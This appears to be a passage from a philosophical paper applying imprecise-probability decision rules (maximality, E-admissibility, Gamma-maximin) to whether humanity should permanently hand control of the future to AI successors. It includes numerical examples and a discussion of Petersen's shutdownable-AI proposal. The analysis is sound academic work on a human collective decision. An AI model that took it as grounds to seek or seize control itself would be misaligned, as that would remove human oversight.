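Let w be the value of handover to a worthy successor, u the value of handover to an unworthy one, and r the value of refusal, with w greater than u. Handover has an expected value of pw + (1 − p)u, so it is at least as good as refusal when

pw + (1 − p)u ≥ r, which rearranges to p ≥ (r − u) / (w − u).

The threshold is therefore t = (r − u) / (w − u). Both rules permit handover if at least one p in the range is at or above t, and refusal if at least one p is at or below t. They permit both options exactly when t lies within the range, including its endpoints.

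In the base case, both rules permit both options, and this holds for a range of values. If a worthy successor is worth 100 and an unworthy one 0, refusal can be worth anything from 10 to 80. If a worthy successor stays at 100 and refusal at 40, an unworthy successor can be worth anything from −200 to about 33.

The formula needs a small change if the value of refusal depends on what the successor would have been like. Let G be the amount that handover gains over refusal when the successor is worthy, and L the amount it loses when the successor is unworthy. The threshold is then L / (L + G), which in the base case is 40 / (40 + 60) = 0.4. Suppose that refusal is worth only 10 if the successor would have been worthy, because humans would have kept vast numbers of conscious AIs in servitude. G rises to 90, L stays at 40, and the threshold falls to about 0.31. Handover then compares better with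 refusal at every p above 0, but the threshold is still well inside the range.

Even without a wide range for p, someone can be unable to decide between handover and refusal. This happens if she has a precise credence of 0.5 in worthiness but can't say whether an unworthy successor would be worth 20 or −100, because her credence lies between the thresholds for those two values.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) studies when a person should delegate to an AI, but it gives her a single probability function. It considers how closely the AI's aims match hers, how accurate its beliefs are, and its "reach", the kinds of decision it gets to face. For her to be willing to delegate every possible decision, the AI must be almost perfectly aligned with her, meaning that if she learned exactly what it believes and wants, she would agree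 with its preferences between actions. Delegation can be worthwhile on average under much weaker conditions. In one example, two agents have the same beliefs and aims, but only one is worth delegating to, because he can open two extra boxes that contain only gains.

Although permanent handover covers every large decision, the demanding result need not apply to it, because the base case only compares handover and refusal as wholes. A successor that made some decisions badly could still be much better overall. Reach affects both w and u, because a successor with options that humans lack could do more good or more harm with them. Someone with an imprecise credence could repeat Herrmann and colleagues' calculation for each probability function in her set. With only two options, delegating or not, maximality and E-admissibility would permit the same choices.

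### Adelstein's estimates

Adelstein, who would value refusal at far less than 40, describes three kinds of future. In an optimal world, people and AIs use resources according to the right values. In a compromise world, they use resources according to a fair bargain among reasonable moral views. An unguided world resembles the present one, in which nobody directs the use of resources by any particular moral view. He guesses that a compromise world has less than a tenth of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than a tenth of the value of a compromise world.

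His reason is that advanced technology will make enormous amounts of value possible, but very little of it will come about unless someone deliberately aims for it. People today make no systematic effort to use resources in ways that most moral theories would endorse, even where this would be easy, and he doesn't expect that to change if humans stay in charge. He thinks refusal probably leads to an unguided world. A successful handover probably leads to an optimal world if there are moral facts, and to a compromise world if there aren't.

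If an optimal world is worth 100, refusal is then worth at most 1. Adelstein says that handing over to a misaligned AI would be "extremely bad", but he gives no number. All the values for an unworthy successor in this table are therefore invented for illustration:

| Worthy successor (w) | Refusal (r) | Unworthy successor (u) | Threshold (t) | What both rules permit when p runs from 0.1 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
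| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | handover only |
| 100 | 1 | −100 | 0.505 | handover or refusal |
| 100 | 1 | −500 | 0.835 | refusal only |
| 10 | 1 | −100 | 0.918 | refusal only |

In the first row, even a 10% chance of a worthy successor is ten times as high as it needs to be, so both rules require handover. In the second row, an unworthy successor is as bad as an optimal world is good, and both rules permit both options again. Refusal is already permissible once an unworthy successor is worth −10 or less.

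The last row applies to someone who doubts that there are moral facts. Adelstein guesses that the best she can expect from handover is a compromise world, worth at most 10 on the same scale. If an unworthy successor would be worth −100, the threshold is above her whole range, and both rules require refusal. So his estimates make human control look very poor, but we can't conclude from them that handover is better unless we also know how bad a failed handover would be.

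The estimates are open to dispute because they assume that value grows roughly in proportion to the resources used well. On that assumption, a flourishing human civilisation that wastes most of the galaxy has achieved almost nothing. Someone who thinks such a civilisation would contain much of what matters could value refusal at 40 or higher.

Adelstein wouldn't hand over at p = 0.1 anyway, unless the alternative were worse. The evidence of alignment that he asks for could raise the bottom of the range. If an unworthy successor is valued at −100, both rules would require handover once the bottom of the range exceeded 0.505. Troffaes points out that under maximality and E-admissibility, removing probabilities from a credal set never adds permissible options. Evidence that only narrows the range can therefore settle the choice, but it can't make a rejected option permissible again.

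### Partial handover

As an alternative to full handover or complete refusal, Adelstein suggests a deal in which humans keep unrestricted control of the solar system and a large share of other resources, while AIs decide how to use the rest of the cosmos. He thinks this could satisfy most people, who care much more about what happens near Earth than about distant galaxies.

Suppose some partial handover of this kind is worth 50 if the successor is worthy and 25 if it isn't (these numbers are also invented). Its expected value is 50p + 25(1 − p) = 25 + 25p. The last column of the table is for a lottery that results in full handover with probability 1/4 and refusal otherwise.

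| p | Handover | Refusal | Partial handover | One-in-four lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 40 | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 40 | 32.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 40 | 35 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 40 | 42.5 | 47.5 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 40 | 45 | 50 |

I set the lottery aside for now. Partial handover is better than full handover when p is below one third, and better than refusal when p is above 0.6. Neither alternative beats it throughout the range, so it is maximal. But it is not E-admissible, because at least one alternative is better at every value of p: refusal below 0.6, and full handover above one third. Partial handover comes closest at p = 0.4, where it is 5 short of the best option.

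Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, compare the credal set to a committee of experts. E-admissibility keeps an option only if at least one expert thinks it is the best available. Maximality keeps it if, for each alternative, at least one expert considers it no worse, and these can be different experts with very different opinions. In the example, a pessimist whose credence is 0.3 prefers partial handover to full handover, and an optimist whose credence is 0.7 prefers it to refusal. Maximality therefore keeps partial handover, even though the pessimist would rather refuse altogether and the optimist would rather hand over completely.

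E-admissibility rejects a compromise only if it isn't the best option at any probability in the range. If partial handover were worth 10 more in both cases, for example, its expected value would be 35 + 25p. It would then be the best option for any p between 0.2 and about 0.47, so both rules would permit it.

### The argument from lotteries

The lottery's expected value is a quarter of 100p plus three quarters of 40, which is 30 + 25p. That is 5 more than partial handover at every p, so once the lottery is available, maximality rules out partial handover too. Any chance of full handover between one in eight and five in twelve gives a lottery that beats partial handover across the whole range of p.

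Troffaes uses an example like this against maximality. A coin's probability of landing heads is between 0.28 and 0.7, and one of the options, which pays 2.35 however the coin lands, is maximal. But a lottery with a 20% chance of a bet that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and an 80% chance of a bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, has an expected value of 2.4 however the coin lands. He concludes that perhaps we shouldn't regard the 2.35 as an optimal choice.

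No lottery can have a higher expected value than an E-admissible option on every P in the credal set, because the option is best on at least one P. On that P, the lottery's expected value is an average of the expected values of its prizes. None of these exceeds the option's expected value, so the average can't either.

When lotteries are always available, the two rules usually agree. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, including Levi, prove a general version of Walley's earlier result in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (2003). They show that if an option isn't best on any probability function in the credal set, some lottery over the options that are best on at least one function beats it on every function in the set. The proof covers credal sets that include their whole boundary, as the range from 0.1 to 0.8 does. If the number of options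 is finite, it also covers sets that include none of their boundary. But Schervish and colleagues also construct a set that includes only part of its boundary, on which the two rules disagree even when lotteries are available.

The result also assumes a credal set without gaps, which might be a problem for beliefs about consciousness. Suppose someone takes only two views seriously, one putting p at 0.2 and the other at 0.7, and doesn't regard anything in between as reasonable. Consider a partial handover worth 50 if the successor is worthy and 35 if it isn't. At 0.2 it is worth 38, which is less than refusal, and at 0.7 it is worth 45.5, which is less than full handover, so it isn't E-admissible. But a lottery between refusal and full handover beats it at 0.2 only if the chance of full handover is below 10%, and at 0.7 only if that chance is above about 18%. No lottery beats it on both views,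 so Troffaes's argument gives this person no reason to reject it.

A defender of maximality could also deny that the lottery is a real option, since people might well refuse to let a random draw decide the future of civilisation. Alternatively, if deciding this way reduced the lottery's value by 10, it would be worth 20 + 25p, which is 5 less than partial handover at every p. Maximality would then permit partial handover again. Preferring a guaranteed compromise to a gamble is a weaker objection, because the values are supposed to include everything that matters about the outcomes. If a certain 25 is better than a one-in-four chance of 0 and a three-in-four chance of 40, then 25 was too low a value for the compromise.

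A more practical problem is that the lottery is available only if society can commit to the result in advance. If the draw comes up "handover", the people who held the lottery have the same beliefs about AI as before, so both rules still permit them to refuse, and those who always preferred refusal have good reason to demand it. Someone facing Elga's two bets similarly needs to make a plan and stick to it.

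### The axioms behind the disagreement

These objections show when maximality can keep partial handover, but E-admissibility rejects it even if no lottery is possible. The axioms De Bock uses to characterise each rule help explain why. He starts from any method of choosing among options, without assuming it involves probabilities. Both rules share a group of conditions he calls Archimedean. These include basic consistency and, roughly, the requirement that an option definitely better than another would still be better if it were made worse by some very small amount. Each rule then adds a different axiom.

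The extra axiom for maximality is that choices are binary, meaning that an option is permissible in a larger set exactly when it is permissible in a pair with each alternative. Both rules permit partial handover in a pair with full handover and in a pair with refusal, so the axiom requires that it also be permissible when all three options are available. E-admissibility violates the axiom because it rules out partial handover in that case.

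The extra axiom for E-admissibility is called mixing. Applied to lotteries, it implies that if adding lotteries over the other options would make an option impermissible, the option was already impermissible without them. Maximality violates this because it permits partial handover when the lottery is unavailable but forbids it when the lottery is offered.

Both axioms are attractive, but nobody with imprecise credences can satisfy the two together. De Bock proves that a method of choice which is Archimedean, binary and mixing must maximise expected value with a single probability function. So each rule violates an axiom that people with precise credences satisfy automatically, and the violation isn't a decisive objection to either rule.

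The disagreement is about what counts as a good enough reason to reject an option. At every p in the range, either full handover or refusal is better than partial handover, but which one depends on p. De Bock interprets rejection as being convinced that some other option is better, without necessarily knowing which. On that interpretation, E-admissibility is right to reject partial handover. A defender of maximality can reply that this doesn't help someone who has to choose what to do instead, because her beliefs don't favour either alternative over partial handover. They don't favour refusal because some of her probabilities are above 0.6, and they don't favour full handover because some are below one third.

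The reply is more convincing on some views of what a credal set represents. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, distinguishes people who have an exact probability judgement but can only describe it roughly from people whose judgement is itself indeterminate. If someone in the first group has a credence somewhere between 0.1 and 0.8, she knows that partial handover is a mistake by her own standards, even without knowing her exact credence, so she should follow E-admissibility. For someone whose judgement is indeterminate, no member of the set is her real credence, so it is less obvious why a permissible option must maximise expected value on one of them. Levi requires this in both cases. He thinks other considerations can then help to choose among the options that pass.

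Jansen and colleagues propose a rule between these two. It keeps an option if different experts support it against different alternatives, as long as the experts' opinions differ by no more than a limit the decision maker sets. A limit of zero gives E-admissibility, and a large enough one gives maximality. For partial handover, one expert needs a credence of at most one third and another needs at least 0.6, so their credences must differ by at least about 0.27. A decision maker can choose partial handover only if they would accept a compromise between experts who differ that much. The rule doesn't determine where to set the limit, but it does show how much disagreement the compromise relies on.

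Jansen and colleagues also suggest measuring how much of the credal set favours each E-admissible option, and say that one could argue for the option with the larger share. In the base case, that is handover, which is best from p = 0.4 to p = 0.8, a range of 0.4, while refusal is best over a range of 0.3. But if the upper limit were 0.65 instead of 0.8, handover's range would shrink to 0.25 and refusal would have the larger share. The evidence about AI successors is not precise enough to choose between those two limits.

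## How an undetermined choice differs from a tie

In the base case, maximality and E-admissibility permit both handover and refusal. A rule can permit two options that aren't equally good, so this doesn't show that the two are tied or that it doesn't matter which one people choose. One way to test for a tie is to make one option slightly better and see whether that settles the choice.

Suppose someone's credence in a worthy successor is exactly 0.4. Handover and refusal are then each worth 40, so any bonus to one of them breaks the tie. If refusal came with a bonus worth 1, she should refuse.

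With a range from 0.1 to 0.8, the same benefit raises refusal to 41, but handover is still worth 80 at the top of the range, and both options remain permissible. A bonus for refusal rules out handover only if it exceeds 40, which is handover's lead at p = 0.8. A bonus for handover rules out refusal only if it exceeds 30, which is refusal's lead at p = 0.1.

In *Take the sugar*, Caspar Hare (2010) describes attitudes like this as insensitive to mild sweetening. Someone with such attitudes has no preference between A and B. They prefer a sweetened version, A+, to A, and B+ to B, but they still have no preference between A+ and B, or between A and B+. Handover and refusal fit this pattern if the sweetener is a bonus of 5, so they aren't equally good. If they were equally good, anything better than refusal would also be better than handover. Refusal with a bonus of 5 is better than refusal at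 every p, but it isn't better than handover at p = 0.8.

Hare's puzzle is about how to choose when you don't know which option comes with a bonus. Imagine two sealed envelopes, one containing an order for handover and the other an order for refusal. A fair coin decided which order went where, and opening the left envelope brings a bonus of 5. However the coin landed, you don't prefer what you'd get from the left envelope to what you'd get from the right, so it seems permissible to open either. But both envelopes give you the same chances of handover and refusal, and only the left one adds a bonus. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend the second argument, on which you must prefer the left envelope.

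If the difficulty comes from a range of probabilities, maximality gives the same answer. The left envelope is worth 25 + 50p and the right one 20 + 50p, so the left is better by 5 at every p. Small bonuses therefore still matter to someone who can't decide between handover and refusal, even though they aren't large enough to settle that choice.

### What it means to permit both

On the simplest reading, both options are permissible. A society could choose handover or refusal, or even decide by tossing a coin, without doing anything wrong by its own standards.

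Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, doubts that calling both options permissible captures the situation. She compares it to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it has no reason to prefer either of two equally good options. Most of us in the donkey's place would pick one and feel fine, but we feel uneasy when we have to make an important decision and can't tell which option has better consequences. That unease is hard to explain if both options are simply permissible.

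One possible reply is that the discomfort comes from what might be lost. In the base case, either choice could have a much lower expected value than the other, whereas at an exact tie their expected values are equal. Someone could find that troubling even if she accepted that both choices were permissible in the base case.

Greaves also considers a stricter rule, which permits an option only if no alternative beats it on any probability function in the credal set. That rule would forbid both handover and refusal. But neither need be abhorrent, and someone told only that both are wrong might as well pick one.

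Greaves finds it more promising to say that it is indeterminate which option is permissible. Handover would be definitely permissible if it were best on every probability function in the set, and definitely impermissible if it were best on none. In the base case it is best on some and not on others, so it is neither definitely permissible nor definitely impermissible. This might explain the discomfort, because a society has to do one definite thing and there is no definite fact about what it may do. But this account doesn't help the society choose, and Greaves isn't sure that the discomfort is rational.

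Another possibility is that expected value doesn't settle the choice and some other reason has to. This is close to Levi's view that other considerations can help to choose among E-admissible options. On this reading, a government that handed over by tossing a coin would have neglected its duty to weigh those considerations.

How the other reason enters the decision then matters a great deal. Suppose Aguirre's concern about who decides is worth 5 in favour of refusal. If people add it to the value of refusal, it changes nothing, because only a bonus above 40 would settle the choice. If they consult it separately, after expected value has failed to give an answer, it does settle the choice. The second approach requires an explanation of why a consideration too weak to matter as a value becomes decisive as a separate reason. Bracketing, which sets aside consequences that people can't assess,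 is one attempt to explain this.

### Does the rule forbid anything?

If maximality permits either option in almost every important choice, we learn little about AI succession from its permitting both handover and refusal. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, gives some reason to think it does.

He compares gifts to two charities. Make-A-Wish grants wishes to seriously ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500. For one wish in 2013, a boy who had finished leukaemia treatment spent a day as Batman's sidekick in San Francisco while thousands lined the streets. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets for about $4.50 each, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500. If you only want to do as much good as possible, the bed nets seem the obvious choice.

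But saving children's lives has other effects. It may increase the population, or it may reduce it, because parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer children. Studies disagree about which effect is larger, and it isn't clear whether a larger population would be good anyway. It could put more strain on the environment, but it could also produce more inventions. Any of this might slightly change the risk of human extinction.

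If the future could contain enormous numbers of people, a tiny change in extinction risk matters more than the lives the nets save directly. Mogensen cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that reducing this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Mogensen thinks the evidence about these indirect effects is so poor that a reasonable credal set includes at least one probability function on which the gift to Make-A-Wish does more good. If so, maximality permits either gift.

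The argument works only if the credal set includes such a function. Mogensen admits he can't prove that it must include one, partly because nobody has a satisfactory theory of how evidence should determine an imprecise credence. He relies instead on an intuition he expects most people to share. He also claims only that maximality is too plausible to rule out, not that it is correct.

E-admissibility gives the same answer as maximality when there are only two gifts, but it could be stricter when there are more. If bed nets do harm on some probability function because they lead to overpopulation, then on that function a good family planning charity would probably do more good than Make-A-Wish. If on every function some alternative does more good than Make-A-Wish, even if it isn't always the same one, E-admissibility forbids the gift to Make-A-Wish. Maximality could still permit it, as with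 partial handover. Mogensen isn't sure that such alternatives exist, since many programmes that looked sensible have had no effect or made things worse.

He doesn't conclude that people should stop buying bed nets. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities, but he doesn't know of a decision theory that supports them without pretending we know more than we do. In later discussion of the paper, he said he suspected that maximality gives too much weight to probability functions on which the nets turn out badly.

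The base case shows why someone might share this suspicion. If the range for p ran only from 0.1 to 0.41, handover would be ahead only near the top of the range, by at most 1, and behind by as much as 30 elsewhere. Maximality would still permit it. We could give less weight to the credence functions at the top, but a complete set of weights would bring us back to a precise credence. Mogensen and the philosopher David Thorstad considered rules inspired by voting theory, which measure how much of the credal set supports each option, but they weren't especially convinced by those either.

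### Greaves on complex cluelessness

Some unpredictable consequences don't create this problem. Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road, which could lead, through a long chain of accidents, to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. Not helping her could do the same in an exactly parallel way. We have no reason to think either outcome is more likely than the other, so they cancel out when we compare expected values. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

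Complex cluelessness, by contrast, arises when we have some reasons to think that one option's unforeseeable consequences would tend to be substantially better, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. The reasons don't cancel out because they aren't symmetrical. For example, an argument that the world is overpopulated rests on different considerations from an argument that it is underpopulated.

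The choice between handover and refusal seems to meet these conditions. Adelstein's case for AI decision-makers and Aguirre's case for human control both deserve some weight, but it isn't clear how much.

Greaves thinks complex cluelessness is common. Her examples include a government deciding whether to go to war or whether to raise taxes to pay for schools, and a person deciding whether to have children or whether to give up caffeine. Most people make decisions like these without being paralysed. She suggests that either the people who find the problem so disturbing in charitable giving are overreacting, or her three conditions don't explain what really bothers them.

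*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019), a reply to Greaves, rejects her distinction between simple and complex cases and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. If that is right, we might be clueless even about helping the old lady, and maximality would forbid still fewer options.

The preprint *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues instead that if we know nothing about whether the far future will be good or bad, we should treat the two as equally probable, which makes its expected value zero. On this view, preventing human extinction does less good per dollar than some global health charities. The same reasoning could turn the choice about AI succession back into a tie. If the far future had an expected value of zero after either handover or refusal, the effects over the next few decades would decide the matter. However, Greaves accepts this kind of reasoning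 only when the possibilities mirror each other, and the arguments for handover and refusal don't.

The choice about succession is still more likely to get a definite answer than Mogensen's choice between charities. In the base case, the disagreement is about a single probability, and evidence about AI could move the whole range to one side of the threshold. More evidence about how well bed nets prevent malaria could not settle Mogensen's choice, because the direct benefits are tiny compared with the possible effects on the far future.

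The base case also leaves out side effects. Suppose new evidence narrowed the range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that handover was ahead by 20 to 40. If we also thought that unforeseen side effects could shift the comparison by 20 in either direction, whatever the value of p, refusal would be permissible again. So better evidence about worthiness can settle the choice only if the side effects are not too large compared with the effects already in the calculation. There is some reason to hope they are not, because handover directly changes who controls the long-run future, whereas a bed net influences the distant future only through side effects.

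### Paying to turn back

If small bonuses don't settle the choice, small costs don't either, and this can lead to a loss that was certain from the start. Suppose that preparing for handover costs 5, because a society has to rewrite its laws and rebuild its institutions. Until the last stage, humans can still change their minds, but they can't recover the cost. There are three possible plans:

| Plan | Expected value | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.8 |
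|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse throughout | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Begin handover and complete it | 100p − 5 | 5 | 75 |
| Begin handover and turn back | 35 | 35 | 35 |

At the start, the society compares refusing, which is worth 40, with completing a handover. Maximality permits it to begin the handover, which is worth 75 at the top of the range. Once the society has given up the 5, maximality permits it either to complete the handover, which is worth between 5 and 75, or to turn back, which is worth 35. If it turns back, it ends up with 35, although it could have had 40 by refusing at the start, whatever the successor was like.

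A society with a precise credence wouldn't do this. It would begin and complete the handover if its credence were above 0.45, and wouldn't begin if it were below. At a credence of 0.4, an exact tie, it would refuse to pay because handover would now be worth 35. Only a society with an imprecise credence could consider the cost too small to rule out beginning and then have no decisive reason to continue.

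The loss could also be much larger. Maximality would permit the first step at any cost up to 40. A society that had turned back once could also begin again, since it could not recover the money it had already lost. Eight round trips at 5 each would cost 40, the entire value of refusal.

As with Elga's two bets, every step is permissible but the whole sequence is foolish. Mogensen points out that we can call the sequence irrational only if we give up the principle that a sequence of acts is rational whenever each act in it is. Giving up that principle seems reasonable, since people often judge a series of choices by its outcome, and the society gained no new good reason to turn back after it started.

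### Judging whole plans

The natural remedy is to apply the rule to plans instead of individual steps. Maximality then permits the society to refuse throughout or to begin and complete the handover, because each is better than the other at some p. It rules out beginning and then turning back, because refusing throughout is better by 5 at every p.

But after the first step, the society can no longer refuse throughout. If it considers only the plans still available, turning back passes the test again. To prevent this, it needs a rule under which it also considers plans that were available earlier.

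Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proposes such a rule, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. Petersen was writing about a proposal for building AI systems that would let people shut them down. The proposal relies on gaps in the system's preferences, and critics had objected that those gaps would lead the system into sure losses. Petersen's rule starts with the plans that are acceptable now and excludes any that another plan had already beaten at an earlier stage.

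The rule builds on one from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015), which rejects any option that is worse than another and any option that is exactly as good as a rejected one. The second part makes no difference in the base case, because if option A is better than option B at every p, A is also better at every p than anything equal to B.

Petersen proves that an agent who follows his rule never chooses a plan worse than another it could have chosen. His proofs assume precise probabilities, with gaps in the preferences themselves. But the society in this example learns nothing between the two steps, so we can treat each plan as a single option with a range of expected values. His result then applies as long as the preferences contain no cycles, and the relation "better at every p" has none.

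The rule prevents the sure loss, but it has a surprising consequence. Once the society has begun the handover, it may not turn back, because refusing from the start would have been better than beginning and then turning back. It has to complete the handover, even though its range of credences still includes p = 0.1, where completing is worth 5 and turning back is worth 35. Requiring the society to take this risk because of a plan that is no longer available looks a lot like the sunk cost fallacy.

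Petersen could reply that the rule never requires anyone to act against a preference. The society doesn't prefer turning back to completing, so its past can settle the choice without overriding a preference. If new evidence lowered the top of the range below 0.4, turning back would be better at every p in the range, and the rule would require it. Without new evidence, the society should worry about p = 0.1 before the first step, and shouldn't begin a handover that it isn't prepared to complete on its present evidence.

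In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that an agent following the rule picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences. Petersen answered that choosing one option doesn't show that the others were impermissible, and that the agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again. In the article, he imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it preferred hay all along.

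That is a fair answer about what the mule prefers, but it is less reassuring for a society that wanted its uncertainty to keep its options open. Such a society would act just like one that had been sure from the start that handover was better, at least until new evidence arrived.

### Successive governments

A plan for handover would probably outlast the government that made it. Petersen considers three ways to follow a plan over time, and each places different requirements on later governments.

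Under resolute choice, the first government picks a plan and its successors carry it out, even if they would now prefer something else. Under sophisticated choice, the first government predicts what its successors will do and takes that into account. Under naive choice, each government looks ahead and makes a new plan. Petersen's rule still prevents sure losses under naive choice when the agent learns nothing new, but only if each government remembers which plans were available earlier and shares its predecessor's preferences.

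Elections are meant to allow those preferences to change. Suppose one government has a precise credence of 0.7 in a worthy successor. It begins the handover, since completing it would be worth 65 and refusing is worth 40. The next government has a precise credence of 0.2. Completing is now worth only 15, so it turns back and gets 35. The society is certain to end up with 5 less than if it had refused at the start, although neither government had an imprecise credence and each chose what it thought best. Maximality can lead a single decision-maker to this kind of loss, but a society can suffer it under any rule if people with different beliefs take turns in power.

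The first government could try to avoid this by predicting what the next government will do. Suppose the next government will turn back with probability q, and that q doesn't depend on whether the AI successor would be worthy. At the top of the range, beginning is worth 75(1 − q) + 35q = 75 − 40q, which is at least 40 as long as q is no more than 0.875. Maximality would therefore permit the first government to begin even if it thought there was a seven in eight chance that the next would turn back, so prediction makes the loss less likely but doesn't rule it out.

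A constitution or treaty could make it very hard for later governments to turn back. But if nobody could stop the process, the first government would in effect have made the permanent decision alone, before anyone had seen how the early stages went. This would defeat the purpose of Adelstein's suggestion that an early handover should be reversible through a legal process. A better commitment would let later governments turn back if the evidence became worse, but not just because they would have chosen differently on the same evidence. That would be hard to write into law, because politicians who wanted to turn back could nearly always point to some new evidence.

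Refusal has a different problem, which is that every new government can reconsider it, whereas a completed handover leaves no human government able to reverse the decision. Suppose that each of twenty successive governments regards both options as permissible and has an independent 10% chance of choosing handover. The chance that all twenty refuse is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so there is about an 88% chance that at least one hands over, even if the evidence never improves and every government leans strongly towards refusal. Judging whole plans doesn't prevent this, because a plan to refuse for nineteen terms and then hand over never switches back from handover to refusal, and neither immediate handover nor permanent refusal is better than it at every p.

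## Gamma-maximin and other rules that give one answer

Maximality and E-admissibility leave the choice in the base case open. Several other rules settle it by adding an attitude towards the range of expected values, such as caution. The best known, Gamma-maximin, selects the option whose lowest expected value across the credal set is highest, which is the option a with the greatest minimum of V(a, P) over all P in C. (Gamma, or Γ, is a common symbol for the credal set.)

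In the base case, refusal is worth 40 at every p, while handover is worth 10 at p = 0.1. Gamma-maximin therefore selects refusal.

### Caution about probabilities

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out which preferences the rule describes. They start from a person's preferences among options, without assuming that she has probabilities. Most of the conditions they place on these preferences are familiar from ordinary expected value theory. For example, she can compare any two options, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.

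One of the rule's two main conditions is uncertainty aversion, which means that if an agent is indifferent between two options, she finds a random mixture of them at least as good as either. In Ellsberg's urn, the lowest expected value of a bet that pays 90 on blue is 0, because there may be no blue marbles, and the same is true of yellow. If a fair coin decides which colour she bets on, the expected value is 30 whatever the mix of marbles, so someone who dislikes unknown odds has a reason to prefer the coin.

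Certainty-independence means that if an agent prefers one option to another, mixing both with a guaranteed outcome in the same proportion doesn't change her preference. The standard independence condition requires this for mixtures with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler need the weaker condition because a risky third option might hedge one of the original options but not the other.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's "Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior" proves that a person who meets its conditions chooses as if she had a set of probability functions and ranked each option by its lowest expected value in that set. This shows what someone who uses Gamma-maximin is committed to, but it doesn't show that anyone ought to be averse to uncertainty, because that aversion is one of the conditions. Another condition is that she can compare any two options, which explains why the rule gives a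 definite answer. Someone who can't compare handover with refusal doesn't meet that condition.

Gilboa and Schmeidler wrote about choice in general, so applying their rule to AI succession is only an illustration, as are the applications of the other rules below. When refusal is worth the same at every p, Gamma-maximin depends only on the lower limit of the range. If p ran from 0.39 to 0.99, handover would be worth between 39 and 99, and the rule would still require refusal. Apart from ties, it requires handover only when the whole range lies above the threshold, where maximality already requires handover, so it requires refusal in every case that maximality leaves open.

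A small difference in the lower limit can therefore change the choice. A limit of 0.41 leads to handover and a limit of 0.39 to refusal, and nobody has evidence about AI successors that could distinguish the two.

Starting from a best guess and deciding how far to trust it can make the limit less arbitrary. The statisticians Hodges and Lehmann proposed ranking options by a weighted average of their expected value on the best guess and their value in the worst possible outcome. As Jansen and colleagues explain, this is the same as applying Gamma-maximin to a particular range around the guess. Suppose someone's best guess for p is 0.45 and she gives it a weight of 0.8. Handover is then worth 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 0 = 36, which is also its lowest expected value if p ranges from 0.36 to 0.56. She would have to give her guess a weight above 8/9 to hand over. How far to trust a guess is a clearer question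 than where exactly a range should end, but it is still hard to answer.

Troffaes describes Gamma-maximin as the best strategy in a game against nature, where nature picks the probabilities that are worst for you. Nothing sets the probability of worthiness in response to what people choose, so the game analogy is no reason to adopt the rule. He considers the rule appropriate for someone interested only in the most pessimistic solution. If people knew nothing about p, so that it ranged from 0 to 1, handover's lowest expected value would be 0, and people following the rule would refuse even if refusal were worth only 1.

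### When caution favours handover

Gamma-maximin selects refusal in the base case because refusal has a guaranteed value of 40. The example assumes this guarantee, but human control might also go badly. Suppose refusal is worth 80 if people use their control well and 0 if they don't, and the credence that they will use it well ranges from one in sixteen to three in four. Refusal's expected value then ranges from 5 to 60. Because its minimum of 5 is below handover's minimum of 10, Gamma-maximin now selects handover.

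It would do so even if p ran only from 0.1 to 0.15, so that handover was worth 15 at most and refusal might be worth 60. The rule ignores the upper end of each option's range. It has no bias towards human control as such, so people who use it to defend refusal must first show that the worst plausible future under human control isn't very bad.

Adelstein's estimates lead to a similar result. If refusal is worth 1 and an unworthy successor is worth 0, handover's lowest expected value is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10, so Gamma-maximin selects handover. If an unworthy successor is worth −100, handover's lowest expected value is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (−100) = −80, so the rule selects refusal.

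### Conscious successors with bad values

Suppose an unconscious successor is worth 0, as in the base case, but a conscious one with bad values is worth −100, perhaps because it would fill the future with minds that suffer. A worthy successor is still worth 100. Let c be the credence that the successor is conscious, and g the credence that its values are good if it is. Handover's expected value is then

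100cg − 100c(1 − g) = 100c(2g − 1).

If c ranges from 0.2 to 0.9 and g from 0.3 to 0.9, the corners of the range are:

| | Good values at 0.3 | Good values at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness at 0.2 | −8 | 16 |
| Consciousness at 0.9 | −36 | 72 |

Gamma-maximin judges handover by its lowest expected value, −36, and so selects refusal. In this worst case, the credence in consciousness is at the top of its range. When g is below one half, a conscious successor is more likely to be terrible than wonderful, so a higher credence in consciousness makes handover worse. It makes handover better if g is above one half.

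The probability of a worthy successor is no longer enough to find the worst case. That probability is lowest, at 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, in the corner where handover is worth −8. The worst case is the corner where handover is worth −36, although the probability there is 0.27.

The result also depends on whether a credence of 0.9 in consciousness is compatible with a credence of 0.3 in good values. If the credence in good values instead rose steadily from 0.3 to 0.9 as the credence in consciousness rose from 0.2 to 0.9, handover's lowest expected value would be about −8. Gamma-maximin gives all the weight to one combination of credences, so people who use it need to be confident that the combination is reasonable.

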